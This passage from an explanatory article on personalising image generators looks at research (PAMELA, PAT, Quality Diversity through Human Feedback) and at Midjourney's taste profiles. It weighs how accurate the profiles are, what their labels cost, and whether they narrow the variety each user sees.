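Even 50% may be too low a standard, because if ten raters prefer one image and five prefer the other, a shared score that follows the majority matches 67% of them. Whether that affects the result depends on how the test counts the raters on each side. The paper also doesn't report HPSv3's accuracy on the same pairs. However, the test treats even a tiny difference on the slider as a preference. When the researchers ignored pairs that a person had rated almost equally, overall accuracy rose to nearly 80%, so some of the failures on contested pairs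 probably come from near-ties that no model could predict.

Known raters had supplied about 320 training ratings each on average, while new raters had supplied 15. Fifteen is probably too few, and another result in the paper supports this. New users had borrowed an identity from known raters on the basis of 15 images. When the team removed the rater-specific numbers from the model, accuracy for new users rose from 70.6% to 71.9%, averaged over PAMELA and two older datasets.

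More ratings won't necessarily help if the method can't use them. With 25 rated images per new user, accuracy on PAMELA was 65.1%, slightly lower than with 15. A blend of five known raters can't represent a taste that none of them has, however many images the new person rates. PAT's weights don't have that limit, but fitting them requires enough choices. PAT reached about 90% accuracy with 100 pairs in its simplest test, which used five dimensions and five simulated users who never made a mistake.

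A small gain in accuracy is also hard to verify for a single user. At an accuracy of 55.23%, a service would need about 710 contested judgements from that user to show with 80% power that the profile beats guessing. At 61.44%, it would need about 150. Most users will never give that many, so a service can check its profiles only on average across users.

A user study shows how much of the benefit comes from matching the viewer. The team used its reward model to rewrite prompts for six raters, and people then compared the results for 18 prompts:

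| Images people compared | Preference score |
|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer's own taste | 1065 |
| Tuned to another person's taste | 1038 |
| Not tuned | 1016 |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 27-point gap between the first two rows means people would choose the image tuned for them over one tuned for somebody else 54% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement over untuned images required no knowledge of the viewer.

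### Taste profiles in products

Midjourney has offered personal profiles since June 2024. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* explains that the generator previously filled gaps in a prompt with the combined preferences of its community. With a profile, it uses the user's own ratings instead. At launch, users had to rank 200 pairs or like 200 images before the feature worked well (Dataconomy, 2024).

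The Decoder reported that the minimum fell to 40 ratings in December 2024. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile should be fairly stable by 200 ratings and still improves at 2,000. At ten seconds per rating, 40 ratings take about 7 minutes, 200 take about 33 minutes, and 2,000 take about five and a half hours. Midjourney publishes no accuracy figures, so it isn't clear how well a profile based on 40 ratings predicts a user's choices, though the research above suggests it would be a rough guide.

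Midjourney reports that personalisation stayed consistent between versions 7 and 8.1, which matters because preference labels otherwise become outdated with each new generator. Midjourney's *Version 8.2* promises images that better match personal taste, especially for people who have rated many images, and a larger pool of images to rate.

Nijijourney, a related service for anime-style pictures, tells users to skip any pair in which they like neither image. Skipping these pairs avoids labels in which the winner is only the less bad of two poor images. Nijijourney says 200 ratings of pictures a user really likes are better than 1,000 ratings of pictures the user doesn't like.

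### Does personalisation narrow what each person sees?

Nijijourney also warns in its instructions that someone who rates only pictures of women will end up with a profile that can't produce good pictures of men. This is a familiar objection to personalisation in general. Giving users different pictures widens the range across all users, but each user may see less variety than before.

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty supports the objection. Suppose 60% of users lean towards glossy pictures and 40% towards matte ones, and everyone picks their own favourite 60% of the time. In the pooled votes, glossy wins only 52% to 48%, because the two groups largely cancel out. A personal score keeps each user's full 60/40 preference, so the same β has a much stronger effect on it. Starting from equal shares, the share of glossy pictures becomes:

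| Training | For users who like glossy | For users who like matte | Over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shared score, β = 0.1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Personal scores, β = 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| Personal scores, β = 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 54% |

At β = 0.1, personal scores make the total output more even, but each user sees almost only their favourite finish. At β = 0.5, each user sees as much variety as under the shared score, and users who prefer matte now get mostly matte pictures. A team that personalises its reward model should therefore optimise it less strongly than it did the shared one.

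The objection is weaker when tastes are strong. If everyone picks their favourite 90% of the time, a shared score at β = 0.1 already makes 96% of pictures glossy. Personal scores then reduce variety only a little for each user, and they spare 40% of users a finish they dislike.

Evidence from real generators is thin, because none of the three research projects measured how much one user's images vary. The closest is a test with PAMELA's reward model. The team rewrote the same prompt twice for each of three users, and both runs produced similar images. For a prompt about raw concrete walls with hanging plants, one user got a mystical forest both times, and another got warm, golden afternoon light. The paper reasonably presents this as proof that the model has found a stable taste. It also means that the second user's next image would probably have golden light too. But the test kept the starting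 noise fixed, so it can't show how much variety different seeds would restore.

Variety across prompts may also suffer. PAT applies the same weights to every prompt, so it will steer the images of a user who generally likes saturated colour towards it, even when they ask for a flat, grey poster. Midjourney lets users keep several profiles and choose between them, so a designer can have one for posters and another for portraits, but each new profile needs its own ratings.

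A team could measure the narrowing without new labels by generating several images per prompt for each user, with the profile on and off, and comparing the average distance between images in each setting.

### Asking people which images differ

A profile records what someone likes, but not which of its pictures they would consider real alternatives. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collect that information directly in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*. A rater sees a reference image and two others, and picks the one more similar to the reference, without having to say which image is best.

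Training turns these answers into a measure of difference. A frozen network converts each image into 512 numbers, and a learned projection reduces them to two, z. If the rater finds image 2 closer to image 1 than image 3 is, the projection learns to reduce

loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is the distance between two images in the new space and m is a fixed margin, like the 0.5 in HERO's loss.

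The two numbers become the axes of a 20-by-20 grid, and a search tries to fill each of the 400 cells with a good image. The search slightly changes the starting noise of an image it has already found, generates a new image and looks up its cell. It keeps the new image if the cell is empty or if the new image matches the prompt better than the one already there. A charcoal fox that scores 0.60 for prompt match can therefore stay in the grid, while a sunlit fox that scores 0.68 loses its cell to another sunlit fox that scores 0.70. In GRPO, the charcoal fox would have competed with both. The search never changes the generator's weights.

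For one bear prompt, the finished grid ran from large bears to small ones along one axis and from rocky to green landscapes along the other. Ding and colleagues compared the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a simple alternative that generates 2,000 images and keeps the 400 that best match the prompt:

| Result on 100 simple prompts | Best of 2,000 | Quality Diversity through Human Feedback |
|---|---|---|
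| Match with the prompt (CLIP score) | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Average DreamSim distance | 0.405 | 0.517 |
| Share of votes for the preferred set | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Share of votes for the more diverse set | 24.8% | 66.7% |

Despite the method's name, DreamSim predicted the answers to the 10,000 similarity questions in this experiment, and no people answered them. It had learned from about 20,000 sets of three images that people had judged. Measuring the result with DreamSim as well favours the method, so the votes are better evidence. Fifty online workers per prompt cast those votes, for one cent per evaluation. Careless votes at that price would mostly have narrowed the gap between the two sides.

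The comparison still favors the new method. In the paper's examples, the alternative is represented by its 16 highest-scoring images, which tend to resemble one another, while the new method is represented by 16 images taken evenly from across its grid. Picking a varied set of 16 from the same 2,000 images would have been a fairer test and requires no search.

Ding and colleagues compared learned measures with hand-made ones only in robotics, where the right answer is known. The tasks were to reach many positions with a robot arm and to reach many places in a maze. The hand-made measure was simply the final position, and a program used those positions to simulate 1,000 similarity judgements for the arm and 200 for the maze. The scores below add up the quality of the solutions over all positions reached:

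| Measure of variety | Arm, all solutions found | Arm, final collection | Maze, all solutions found | Maze, final collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Learned from judgements during the search | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Learned from judgements made beforehand | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |

The learned measure guided the search almost as well as the hand-made one, but it was much worse at deciding which solutions to keep. For images, deciding what to keep matters more, because users see only the final collection. On the arm, spreading the judgements over the search also helped, since early solutions don't resemble the later, better ones. Flipping 5% of the answers for the arm did almost no harm, but flipping 20% lowered the first score from 72.5 to 62.6.

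Real raters would probably disagree more than that, because similarity depends on what a person looks at. A photograph of a fox resembles a photograph of a dog in style and a charcoal drawing of a fox in subject. Albuquerque and colleagues found that raters compared the variety of image sets well only when the question named an attribute, and naming one should work here too. A question such as "Which image is closer in style?" would give a separate measure for style. The search also still needs a quality score, and any biases in that score would affect the results.

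DiverseGRPO uses DreamSim to determine which images in a group are similar, so its bonus for rare images also depends on those 20,000 human similarity judgements.

### What the extra labels cost

The following comparison assumes that every judgement takes ten seconds, although sliders, rankings and sets of three may take longer. The first row is an illustrative dataset with one judgement per pair.

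| What the labels are for | Judgements shared by all users | Extra judgements for each new user |
|---|---|---|
| One shared score | 100,000 (278 hours) | None |
| PAT | 36,000 (100 hours) | 31 to 60 (5 to 10 minutes) |
| PAMELA's reward model | 70,000 (194 hours) | 15 (2.5 minutes) |
| PIGReward | Existing Pick-a-Pic pairs | Up to 15 in the tests (2.5 minutes) |
| DreamSim's measure of similarity | 20,000 (56 hours) | None |

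Personal scores still depend on shared labels, because every method needs a large common set before a few answers from one person are useful. The number of extra judgements then grows with the number of users. At 40 choices each, PAT would need more judgements than the shared score once it had more than 1,600 users. A company gets those choices free from people who want better pictures, but a research group has to pay for them. Profiles built from the fewest answers are also the least reliable, as PAMELA's results with 15 ratings show.

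Similarity labels are cheaper because the same set works for all users, reward models and training methods. But new labels are needed when generators start producing kinds of images that the old ones don't cover.

A team that already pays for preference labels can prepare for personal scores at almost no cost by storing an anonymous identifier with each answer and giving some pairs to several people. But the team then holds a record of each person's taste. *Personalize at Test Time* warns that both the choices and the fitted weights may reveal sensitive information, so they need protection even without a name attached.
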